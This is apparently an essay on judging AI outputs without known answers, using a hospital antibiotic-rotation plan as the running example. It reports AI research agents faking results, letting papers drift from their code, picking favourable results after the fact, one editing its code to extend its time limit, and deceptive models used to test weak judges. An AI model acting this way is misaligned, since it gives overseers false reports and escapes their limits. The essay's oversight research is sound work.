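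The reviewers who saw the files were different models with different instructions, so the fall in scores is not purely an effect of the files. The researchers' own inspection is better evidence. It also shows that the paper-only score had little to do with honesty, since the agent with the best score had about six times as many mismatched papers as Codex.

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, describes twelve weeks in which 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote studies, shared their code and reviewed each other's work. One laboratory's agents ran a journal. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, reports that the journal's referees, who read only the text, caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. An objection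 from these referees was therefore almost useless for telling whether the author had fixed the problem.

Reading or running the code worked much better. While the referees were unavailable, the agent editing the journal read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious mismatch between the code and the paper's claims in each. In one, a script had replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Later, a guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 overturned the main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. About half of the major objections were therefore not fatal, which nobody could have known from the text alone.

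The agents were much worse at interpreting their results than at reporting them accurately. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, the agents treated this as proof that no effect existed. Comparing a paper with its logs would not catch that mistake, because the numbers match.

### When nobody has done the work yet

No hospital has tried the rotation plan, so it has no logs, but the committee can still check the plan's sources. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from CISAC, a Stanford research centre, describes official documents that would have failed this check. South Africa's government withdrew a draft national AI policy after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were to research that did not exist. By one count, a report from the EU's cybersecurity agency had 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492.

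Published research can also provide evidence about a plan's methods. Moussa, Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues (2025) built ScholarEval, a system that splits a research idea into its methods, searches for papers that tried something similar, and summarises the evidence for and against each method. They tested it on 117 ideas in four fields, using 1,076 points that human reviewers had made about those ideas. ScholarEval covered more of these points than any other system tested, and over 20% more than OpenAI's Deep Research.

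The committee could use a search like this to learn how earlier rotation schemes turned out. The search helps least with the most original part of a plan, because there are no earlier attempts to find. Finding no precedent should lower the committee's confidence in its own judgement more than its opinion of the plan.

### How much a pass is worth

Passing a necessary condition does not confirm that an output is good, and how far it raises the chance depends on how many bad outputs also pass. Suppose a share π of outputs is good, every good output passes, and a share β of the bad ones passes too. The share of passing outputs that are good is then

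π / (π + (1 − π)β).

If 20 of 100 plans are good and half of the 80 bad ones pass, the committee is left with 20 good plans and 40 bad ones, so a plan that passes has a one in three chance of being good. With five conditions that each catch half of the remaining bad plans, 2.5 bad plans would survive on average, and the chance would rise to 89%. But if 40 of the bad plans have faults that nobody thought to put on the list, the chance cannot exceed one in three, however many conditions the committee adds.

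Codex's papers in ResearchArena nearly always matched their files, but 41% had too few experiments to support much of a conclusion. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, found that two automated research systems selected favourable results after the fact, which can happen even when every number in a paper is correct.

### Good outputs that fail and bad ones that pass

A condition written in advance describes the kind of answer its author expected. One draft condition in *Into the Unknown* required a particular software setting in a model of the forces between atoms. The scientist replaced it with the physical property the setting was meant to guarantee, that an isolated atom has zero energy. Another required the agent to justify its method from one narrow branch of the literature, and the scientist widened this to physics, chemistry and applied mathematics. Without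 these edits, the grader could have failed a valid method for being unfamiliar. The scientists probably missed some conditions of this kind, because they edited before seeing any of the papers.

An invalid shortcut can be hard to tell from a clever one. In a quantum-computing task, one agent skipped required runs on two resource-intensive test problems, arguing that the results would be identical to ones it already had. It had confirmed this on two other problems. Lee and colleagues treated this as an unauthorised reduction in scope. If the argument was right, the missing runs would have changed nothing, but a judge who waives the condition has to check the argument instead. A sensible compromise is to let whoever produced an output contest a condition and have an expert rule on the objection.

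The opposite problem is a system that learns to satisfy the list of conditions. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) warns that agents may exploit whatever their instructions leave unstated, and gives the example of an earlier system that edited its own code to extend its time limit. *Into the Unknown* may contain a milder case. The grader checked only two or three conditions per paper on whether numbers could be traced, and Claude Opus 5.5 did well on them. But Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program could certify only 14% of the numbers in Opus 5.5's papers, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They suggest that Opus 5.5 reports its headline numbers correctly and the rest less carefully, though they have not confirmed this.

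Selection can produce the same effect even if no one intends it. If a laboratory generates a thousand plans and keeps those that pass, most of the remaining faults will be ones the list does not cover. Keeping some conditions secret makes the list harder to game, but then good plans will sometimes fail a condition that their authors could easily have met had they known about it. The committee could avoid much of this by publishing its conditions and choosing at random which figures and sources to trace.

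### Five conditions for the antibiotic plan

The committee might write down these conditions before it reads the proposal. The first two are about whether the plan could work, and the other three are about harm.

| Condition | How to check it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| No gene now common on the wards protects bacteria against two consecutive drugs in the schedule | Test stored samples from patients | Genes that arrive later, and bacteria that collect a separate gene for each drug |
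| Every cited study exists and found what the plan reports, and every infection figure matches hospital records | Read the studies and recompute the figures | Unfavourable studies that the plan leaves out |
| The schedule does not increase any ward's use of the last-line drug | Compare the schedule with pharmacy records | Extra use by doctors whose patients do not respond to the scheduled drug |
| Doctors can depart from the schedule for a patient with an allergy or a resistant infection | Read the plan's rules for exceptions | Doctors who are too busy to ask for an exception |
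| The plan names a level of resistance at which the wards return to their current practice | Confirm that the laboratory can measure it every month | Resistance that appears first in another hospital, or that persists after the wards stop |

A plan could meet all five conditions and achieve nothing, because none of them requires comparing rotation with what the wards do now. The conditions about harm cover only the hospital network's own wards and patients, so resistance that spreads to nursing homes would not violate any of them.

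The third condition could also reject a good plan. Suppose the AI system proposes using the last-line drug heavily for two weeks to eliminate one dangerous strain, so that doctors need much less of it over the next five years. That plan fails, although it might protect the drug better than any plan that passes. The committee could instead require that total use over five years does not rise. That would allow the plan, but the committee could no longer determine from pharmacy records whether the plan meets the condition. Someone would have to forecast how much of the drug the wards will need.

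## Testing whether the system's answers fit together

Nobody can yet check a forecast of how much of the last-line drug the wards will need. But the committee can ask the AI system for several related forecasts and see whether they could all be right. Suppose the system forecasts 400 doses next year, a fall in each of the two years after that, and 1,500 doses over all three years. At least one of these forecasts is wrong, because if use starts at 400 doses and then falls, the three-year total must be less than 1,200.

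A consistency check tests whether a system's answers to related questions obey a rule that the true answers must obey. The tester needs to know the rule, but not the answers.

### Finding errors in a chess engine

Fluri and colleagues state the idea in a general form. If the inputs x₁, …, xₙ stand in some relation P, then the true answers y₁, …, yₙ must stand in some relation Q. The tester looks for inputs that satisfy P but get answers from the system that violate Q. For example, a strain resistant to the last-line drug that appears within one year has also appeared within three, so the three-year probability must be at least as high as the one-year probability. If a system gives 30% for one year and 20% for three, at least one of the numbers is wrong, but the check can't show which.

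A violation proves an error only if the rule has no exceptions. Fluri and colleagues mostly kept to such rules, and accepted that they would miss errors a looser rule might catch. For the hospital, one possible rule is that using more of the last-line drug leads to more resistance, but the two-week plan to eliminate a dangerous strain might be an exception. If the system's answers broke that rule, a doctor would still have to decide whether they were wrong.

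Chess has several consistency rules without exceptions. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human, rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting it doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. It should also stay the same when a player makes the only legal move.

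| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

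Large failures were rare (0.09% of 200,000 positions, or 180), but some were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move allowed White to checkmate.

With eight times as much search, the number of failures fell only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also looked for failures using a genetic algorithm that kept modifying positions to make the inconsistency worse. It found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did, though fewer small ones. A committee that tries a few questions at random could therefore miss the worst inconsistencies.

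Consistency checks can also work where experts disagree about the right answer, as long as they agree about how two cases compare. For example, people disagree about which suspects should get bail, but hardly anyone would argue that a worse criminal record should improve a suspect's chances. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, whether 1,560 suspects should get bail, then asked again with altered criminal records. In 78 cases the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record.

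### Measuring inconsistency as a guaranteed profit

Some violations are too small to justify rejecting a forecaster, such as giving two opposite outcomes probabilities of 50% and 51%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures the size of a violation by the risk-free profit (arbitrage) a trader could make from the forecaster's probabilities.

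The forecaster's probabilities serve as opening prices in an imaginary market. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ receives ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it does not, where a negative amount is a loss. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. It is zero if the probabilities are coherent, meaning they obey the rules of probability.

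Suppose the system gives a probability of 0.6 that the schedule will reduce resistant infections and, in a separate conversation, 0.6 that it will not. The trader moves both prices to 0.5. If infections fall, the trader loses 0.182 on the first price and gains 0.223 on the second:

ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4) = ln(0.25/0.24) ≈ 0.041.

If infections do not fall, the loss and the gain swap, so the trader earns 0.041 either way. With any other pair of prices, the trader would earn less in at least one of the two outcomes.

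Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as inconsistent if the profit is at least 0.01, which is roughly the profit from giving two opposite outcomes probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. The measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a total that is off by 0.1, but they give a profit of about 0.057. This suits a committee worried about rare disasters, since the difference between a 1% and an 11% risk of losing the last-line drug usually matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

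They applied ten checks to forecasters built on eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some questions came from prediction markets and others from news articles. The outcomes were already known, so they could compute each forecaster's Brier score. The table gives the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score for four of the checks and for all ten together. A positive number means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

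| Check | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| For comparison: errors on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

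The correlations for all ten checks are only a little higher than those for MMLU, so much of the relationship may exist because better models are better at both consistency and forecasting. The check on conditional probabilities had a much stronger correlation, though it is probably somewhat inflated because this was the best of ten checks on a small set of forecasters. The correlations also compare forecasters, not single answers, so they could help the hospital choose between two AI systems but don't show that a particular forecast about the rotation plan is accurate.

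Making a forecaster more consistent does not reliably make it more accurate either. Paleka and colleagues wrote a program that puts several related questions to a model, computes the trader's best prices and reports those instead of the model's answers. The results became more consistent on the check the program used, but neither consistency on other checks nor accuracy reliably improved.

Fluri and colleagues saw something similar when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Serious violations on opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but on reworded questions they rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything would pass both checks but fail the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. This may be partly why the conditional check is more informative.

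### How consistent newer models are

According to *LogiConBench*, leading models already score above 95% on earlier, simpler benchmarks of logical consistency, but its own problems, which combine many rules, remain difficult for them.

Models do worse on conceptual questions, such as those in philosophy. ACCoRD, the consistency test in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, asks separate copies of a model for probabilities or preferences. A model wrote nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types for the test, but Cooper and colleagues compute the index using only the 567 they checked themselves. In August 2026, the best models were still well below perfect consistency.

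*Latent Coherence* (Potash, October 2026) tested whether seven frontier models' probabilities obey the law of total probability. Suppose the probability of an event X depends on a hidden fact z, such as whether a source is careful or careless. Then P(X) must equal the sum of P(z) × P(X given z) over every possible value of z.

In one test item, three sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. The evidence gives a probability of 0.258 that one of them, a newspaper, is careful. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability must therefore be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash put each question to the model in a separate conversation so it could not adjust one answer to fit another.

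The measure of inconsistency is the residual,

r = logit P̂(X) − logit D,

where P̂(X) is the model's direct answer, D is the total computed from its answers to the other questions, and logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)). The unit is called log-odds. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash generated the items from known probabilities, which made it possible to measure each model's error as well.

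| Model | Average size of residual | Average error of direct answer | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Within every model, answers with larger residuals tended to have larger errors, so the residual is some guide to which answers to distrust. Part of this correlation is mechanical. The distance between the direct answer and D can't be greater than the sum of their distances from the truth:

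|r| ≤ |logit P̂(X) − logit P(X)| + |logit D − logit P(X)|.

A residual of 0.6 therefore means that at least one of the two estimates is off by 0.3 or more. Even when the residual is zero, both estimates can be wrong by the same amount. GPT-6.1 Sol had an average residual of 0.08 and an average error of 0.34, so most of its error did not show up as inconsistency. Some of that error comes from items that describe probabilities only in words, where a model may take "usually" to mean a different number from the one Potash used.

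The residual also doesn't show which estimate to keep. When a model's two estimates differed by more than 0.5, the one computed from its other answers was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini and 28% for Haiku.

Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to find out whether repeating a question would help. GLM and Gemini had the same average residual, but GLM's residuals mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's inconsistencies tended to persist under every wording. Longer reasoning made no clear difference.

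When an item stated every number and had a simple structure, all seven models were almost perfectly consistent. The residuals were largest when the evidence was verbal and the event depended on several linked claims, reaching an average of 0.80 for Haiku. The rotation plan is more like these harder items.

One of the failures could easily occur in the hospital case. DeepSeek was asked what share of batteries from two production lines would keep their capacity if all were charged slowly. It answered 67%, the share among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. The right answer was about 60%, because the two lines differed in both quality and how their batteries were charged. DeepSeek had answered all the component questions correctly, so the check exposed the mistake. The committee could use the same check to see whether the system has confused low infection rates on wards that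 chose to rotate drugs with the effect of making every ward rotate them.

### Choosing answers because they fit together

A more ambitious use of consistency is to find the right answers as well as expose wrong ones. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* with a method called internal coherence maximization, which labels a large set of statements true or false without any human labels.

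The method relies on a pretrained model, meaning one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training. For any proposed set of labels, it measures how well the model could predict each label from all the others. The score for the whole set is

U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ given xᵢ and all the other labelled statements) − (number of contradictions),

where xᵢ is a statement, yᵢ is its label and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is high when all the labels follow a pattern that the model recognises. The second helps to rule out useless patterns, such as giving every statement the same label.

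Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. To be logically consistent, the labels only need to mark one statement in each pair as true. The labels that make honesty and correct code the harmless options score best because the model associates both with harmlessness. Labels that make lying and cheating harmless would be just as consistent, and would score lower only because of what the model has already learned about the word "harmless".

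There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the program starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then adds or changes one label at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, so that it doesn't get stuck.

Llama models trained on the resulting labels did almost as well as models trained on correct ones. They scored 77.0% against 78.1% at checking solutions to school mathematics problems, and 90.9% against 92.0% at recognising common misconceptions. In another task, the model had to say which of two blog posts a man had written. With either set of labels, it was right about 80% of the time. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, so training on their labels would have held the model back.

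Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which the method should fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model to pick the better poem in each pair. It did no better than guessing, because its idea of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. The committee may have the same problem if its aims are unusual. It might care much more about keeping the last-line drug effective than most writers on hospital infections do, and a coherent set of labels would probably reflect the writers' priorities.

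### Coherent labels for the wrong concept

In most of the tests by Wen and colleagues, the right concept was also an obvious one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that this will often not be true of real tasks. They tested a method that is related to internal coherence maximization but takes less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its earlier labels. They also tested several methods that look for truth in a model's internal activity, but they did not test internal coherence maximization itself.

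One challenge is that some other feature may be more prominent than truth. Adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen one of two solutions to a mathematics problem lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the tense of a solution lowered it by less than 2 points for most methods, presumably because tense is less prominent. On a set of political statements, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning, even when the prompt was about whether they were factually correct.

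Another challenge is that bad examples may be scarce. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on computer commands, at least 99% of them harmless, then tested whether they ranked harmless commands above malicious ones. None of the unsupervised methods ranked more than 75% of pairs correctly, while guessing would get 50%. Scarcity did not always hurt, since some methods did well on mathematics after training on only incorrect solutions. A hospital would have the same problem, because few past treatment plans led to disaster.

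Finally, some questions have no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on a mix of mathematics problems and statements of political values. A good method should report low confidence on the values, but every method was about as confident on them as on the mathematics. The committee could therefore receive a confident answer about how to weigh deaths this year against the drug's future, with no sign that it had a choice to make.

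Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go undetected. With no correct answers to compare against, nobody would notice that the labels track political leaning, or resemblance to published guidelines, until someone acted on the labels and got bad results.

### Why coherence might favour the truth, and when it doesn't

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that choosing coherent answers should lead to true ones because the pretrained model used to measure coherence connects the answers to the world. The paper defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole set. This probability is that of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. A conspiracy theory can be internally consistent, but the model should still give it a low probability because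 it contradicts so much of the model's training data.

They also prove a theorem about a learner that has some correct labels and penalises sets of answers to which a model assigns low probability. The theorem guarantees a minimum accuracy in the worst cases, and that minimum is highest when the model is as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. A pretrained model is usually the closest available because it has learned from the most data. Qiu and colleagues point out that a higher guaranteed minimum does not imply better results in typical cases, and they have not compared their method directly with alternatives.

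One of their experiments supports the idea more directly. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems and, when told to, solutions that were convincing but incorrect. A very small model, acting as the judge, gave higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it scored each one alone. But the honest solutions scored higher when the researchers measured how much solutions to related problems helped the judge predict one another. This is encouraging, because the judge was far too weak to follow the mathematics. However, the deceptive solutions came from a simple instruction, and a system that had learned to deceive might produce false answers that fit together better.

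The argument depends on false systems fitting the training data worse than the truth does. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability each model gave to the correct solution and every possible wrong one. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution a 50% share.

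When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution the higher probability in 59.0% of pairs. When all the errors on a type of problem followed a single false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% in models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters, and about 50% in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion. The values below 50% arose mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, which makes them more probable, so these values are not evidence that the models preferred the false rule. The models had learned the false rule about as readily as the true one. When false solutions outnumbered correct ones by three to two, the model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs.

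The one exception was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. With that rule, the correct solution got 55.6% at 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation. The first version of the paper claimed that more complicated false rules are easier for a model to reject, but Krestnikov withdrew that claim after better measurements. The paper makes no claims about production models, which are trained on far more varied text, where a false rule of arithmetic would conflict with much else.

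The two papers are compatible. Coherent answers will tend to be true if the truth is systematic and the errors in the training data are scattered, but coherence can preserve errors that are systematic too. A misprinted dose in one study conflicts with the other studies. But if nearly every study of drug rotation counted infections only on the wards that rotated drugs, those studies would all miss resistance that appeared elsewhere, and a model could learn a coherent but false picture from them. Specialists who had read the same studies might share the error.

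### Questions about the antibiotic plan

The committee should write its questions before it sees any answers and ask each one in a new conversation. Each question should also specify whether the network adopts the schedule. Otherwise the system might answer one question assuming that the committee will reject the schedule, and the answers could conflict without any of them being wrong.

| What to ask | What the answers must satisfy | Exceptions |
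|---|---|---|
| How likely is resistance to the last-line drug to appear within one, three and ten years? | The probability never falls as the period gets longer | None |
| How likely is the drug to become ineffective? How likely is this to happen while other infections fall? | The second probability is no higher than the first | None |
| How good is the schedule if the plan lists the wards in a different order? | The assessment stays the same | None, if the order has no effect on treatment |
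| Should a hospital adopt the schedule if one gene protects bacteria against two consecutive drugs? Should an otherwise identical hospital without the gene? | If the first should, so should the second | Possible, so a doctor should review any violation |

The committee can also use the law of total probability to decide what evidence to collect. Suppose the system gives a 70% chance that resistant infections will fall within a year. When asked separately, it gives a 40% chance that the shared gene is common on the wards, a 20% chance of success if it is common and an 80% chance if it is not. Together these imply an overall chance of 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 56%, so the residual is about 0.6 and at least one of the four numbers is wrong. A laboratory can test whether the gene is common. If it is, the system's own answers imply that the schedule will probably fail, despite the overall forecast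 of 70%.

The committee should not copy Potash's formula exactly for rare disasters, because it treats every probability below 1% as 1%. A system could put the risk of losing the last-line drug at 0.4% in one conversation and 0.001% in another and still have a residual of zero. Potash also left out items with true probabilities below 10%, so the results are weak evidence of how consistent models are on risks like this one.

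Now suppose the system wrongly estimates only a 1% chance that resistant bacteria will spread between hospitals. It gives a 30% chance of losing the last-line drug if they spread and a 0.1% chance if they don't. The overall risk is then 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.4%, which matches the figure the system reports. If the real chance of spread is 50%, the risk of losing the drug is about 15%, nearly forty times higher.

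The system could pass every check in the table, however the questions are worded, because all its answers follow from the same false premise. Asking it more questions might never reveal the problem. But the committee could learn from the network's records of patient transfers that 1% is far too low.

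## Scoring judges against one another

A doctor who arranges patient transfers could tell immediately that the AI system underestimates how often resistant bacteria spread between hospitals, so the committee has good reason to consult several judges. It also has to motivate them to think carefully and say what they believe, especially if most of their colleagues favour the plan. A proper scoring rule can't do this if the committee turns the plan down, because there will be no outcome to score.

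Peer prediction replaces the missing outcome with another judge's report. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proved that honest reporting under this method is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no judge can expect a better score by lying while the others are honest.

### Using a colleague's report instead of the truth

Suppose each doctor reads the rotation plan and privately decides whether it is safe. A doctor who finds it unsafe has some reason to think others will too, so she estimates a 60% chance that a randomly chosen colleague finds it unsafe. A doctor who finds it safe estimates a 20% chance. Each doctor reports only "safe" or "unsafe". The scoring system converts the report into the matching forecast, 60% or 20%, and computes its Brier penalty from the colleague's report. The table gives the expected penalties, where lower is better.

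| Doctor's private view | What colleagues do | Penalty for reporting "unsafe" | Penalty for reporting "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Report honestly | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Safe | Report honestly | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Either | Always say "safe" | 0.36 | 0.04 |

A doctor does best by being honest when her colleagues are honest, but if they say "safe" whatever they think, she does best by saying it too. This uninformative agreement is therefore also an equilibrium, and its penalty is lower, at 0.04 compared with an average of 0.19 when everyone is honest. The doctors can reach it without conspiring if each expects the others to approve whatever the hospital's managers want.

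The method also assumes that all the doctors share the same starting beliefs. The scoring system must be given those beliefs to compute the 60% and the 20%. A hospital could estimate these figures from past reviews of similar plans, but for a truly novel plan it would have to guess.

Finally, a doctor's impression has to be evidence about what her colleagues will report. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) describes AI agents that tried to design a peer-prediction scheme for honest grading. Their scheme scored each grader against a number independent of what the grader had observed, so graders gained nothing by being honest, and a reviewing agent rejected it.

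### The Bayesian truth serum

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a way to score judges without knowing their starting beliefs. Each judge gives her own answer and predicts what share of the judges will give each answer. An answer scores highly if it is more common than the judges collectively predicted, even if it is not the most common answer.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, write out the score in full. A judge who gives answer k receives

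ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ),

where x̄ₖ is the share of judges who gave answer k, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of their predictions for that share, yⱼ is this judge's own prediction for answer j, and α is a weight, usually 1. The part before the plus sign is the information score. The rest is the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

Suppose every expert predicted that 15% of the experts would call the antibiotic plan unsafe, but 30% did. Those who said "unsafe" get an information score of ln(0.30/0.15), or about 0.69, and those who said "safe" get ln(0.70/0.85), or about −0.19. Each expert also gets a prediction score of 0.30 × ln(0.15/0.30) + 0.70 × ln(0.85/0.70), or about −0.07. The totals are 0.62 for "unsafe" and −0.27 for "safe", although most experts said "safe".

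The doctors from the earlier example show why this rewards honesty. A doctor who finds the plan unsafe expects 60% of her colleagues to agree. She also expects the other 40% to predict that only 20% will say "unsafe", which lowers the geometric mean of the predictions to about 39%. She therefore expects "unsafe" to be more common than predicted. The same reasoning applies to a judge who thinks she is in the minority, as long as she expects her view to be more common than the others predict.

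Doctors who agree to call every plan safe also gain nothing on average, because when α is 1, the whole group's scores add up to zero whatever anyone reports.

The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes a very large group with shared starting beliefs. On a committee of ten, one member's answer moves the share giving that answer by ten percentage points, though later variants of the method work with small groups. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist. The scores heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the fake items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful.

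The method can also train models. Mytsyk and colleagues sampled a group of answers to each true/false question from one model, treated them as if they came from separate judges, and used the truth-serum score as the model's reward. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure from a user 4% of the time, down from 23%. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%, although the training did not use the correct answers.

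This worked because the model already had more accurate information than its answers reflected. The truth serum rewards sincere answers, but a sincere answer can be wrong. The 30% who call the rotation plan unsafe might have read the transfer records, or they might have heard the same false rumour, and they would score ln 2 either way. The committee should treat a surprisingly common answer as a reason to ask the experts who gave it what they know.

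### Reciprocal scoring

Some questions, such as whether a last-line drug will still work in ten years, will be answered too late to reward forecasters for accuracy. Reciprocal scoring instead scores each forecaster on how well she predicts the median forecast of another group of forecasters, so organisers can compute her score as soon as that group has finished. If she expects the other group to be careful and well informed, she should try to work out what the evidence supports, because the group's median will probably be close to that.

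The incentive to report honestly weakens when a judge knows something the other group doesn't. Suppose a doctor has read the transfer records and puts the risk of losing the drug at 15%. She sees a one in four chance that the other group has read them too and will also say 15%. Otherwise she expects it to say 0.4%. If the organisers score her by the squared distance from the group's forecast, she gets the best expected score by reporting 0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 0.4%, or about 4%. Letting the groups exchange evidence first would bring her report closer to her belief, but it would also let one group's mistakes spread to the other.

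### Using a small model to score large ones

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, acting as the judge, estimates how likely one answer (the target) is, then estimates it again after reading another model's answer (the source). The source earns

ln P(target given source) − ln P(target).

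If reading the source raises the target's probability from 1% to 4%, the source's score is ln 4, or about 1.39. The program repeats this for every pair of answers and adds up the scores, without the judge having to decide which answer is right.

Their data included 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. In one experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the judge had only 135 million parameters. This retraining worked better than training on direct ratings from a judge with 7 billion parameters.

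Peer prediction also resisted deception better when the judge was much smaller than the models it scored. Judges that rated answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the judge's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak judge relies more on the source because it can't work out the answer alone, so an honest source helps it a lot and a deceptive one does more damage.

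They also measured how well each method's scores correlated with whether an answer was correct, using answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

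Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but the negative ones mean that peer prediction with a large judge slightly favoured wrong answers. A smaller judge doesn't always work better. When Qiu and colleagues compared an honest and a deceptive version of one 7-billion-parameter model, a 0.5-billion-parameter judge scored the honest version higher on 80% of questions, a 3-billion-parameter judge on 44%, and a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family on 74%. They recommend first trying candidate judges on some questions with known answers.

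The correlation between average score and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across mathematics topics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is discouraging for fuzzy tasks, which probably have more in common with the humanities than with mathematics.

Another weakness is deception by several models at once, since the proofs cover only the case where one model is deceptive and the others are honest. With a 7-billion-parameter judge and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two participants were deceptive. A 360-million-parameter judge still favoured honest answers when half the participants were deceptive, but its results were mixed when three out of four were.

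### Asking specialists what they can rule out

A specialist who cannot name the right answer may still know that it lies outside her own field. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses these judgments to estimate how often an AI system is right.

Suppose the system attributes each of 200 past outbreaks to one of four causes: contaminated equipment, transferred patients, staff hands or the water supply. The hospital has one specialist for each cause. For each outbreak, it picks a specialist at random and asks only whether her cause was responsible. About 150 of the 200 answers will be no.

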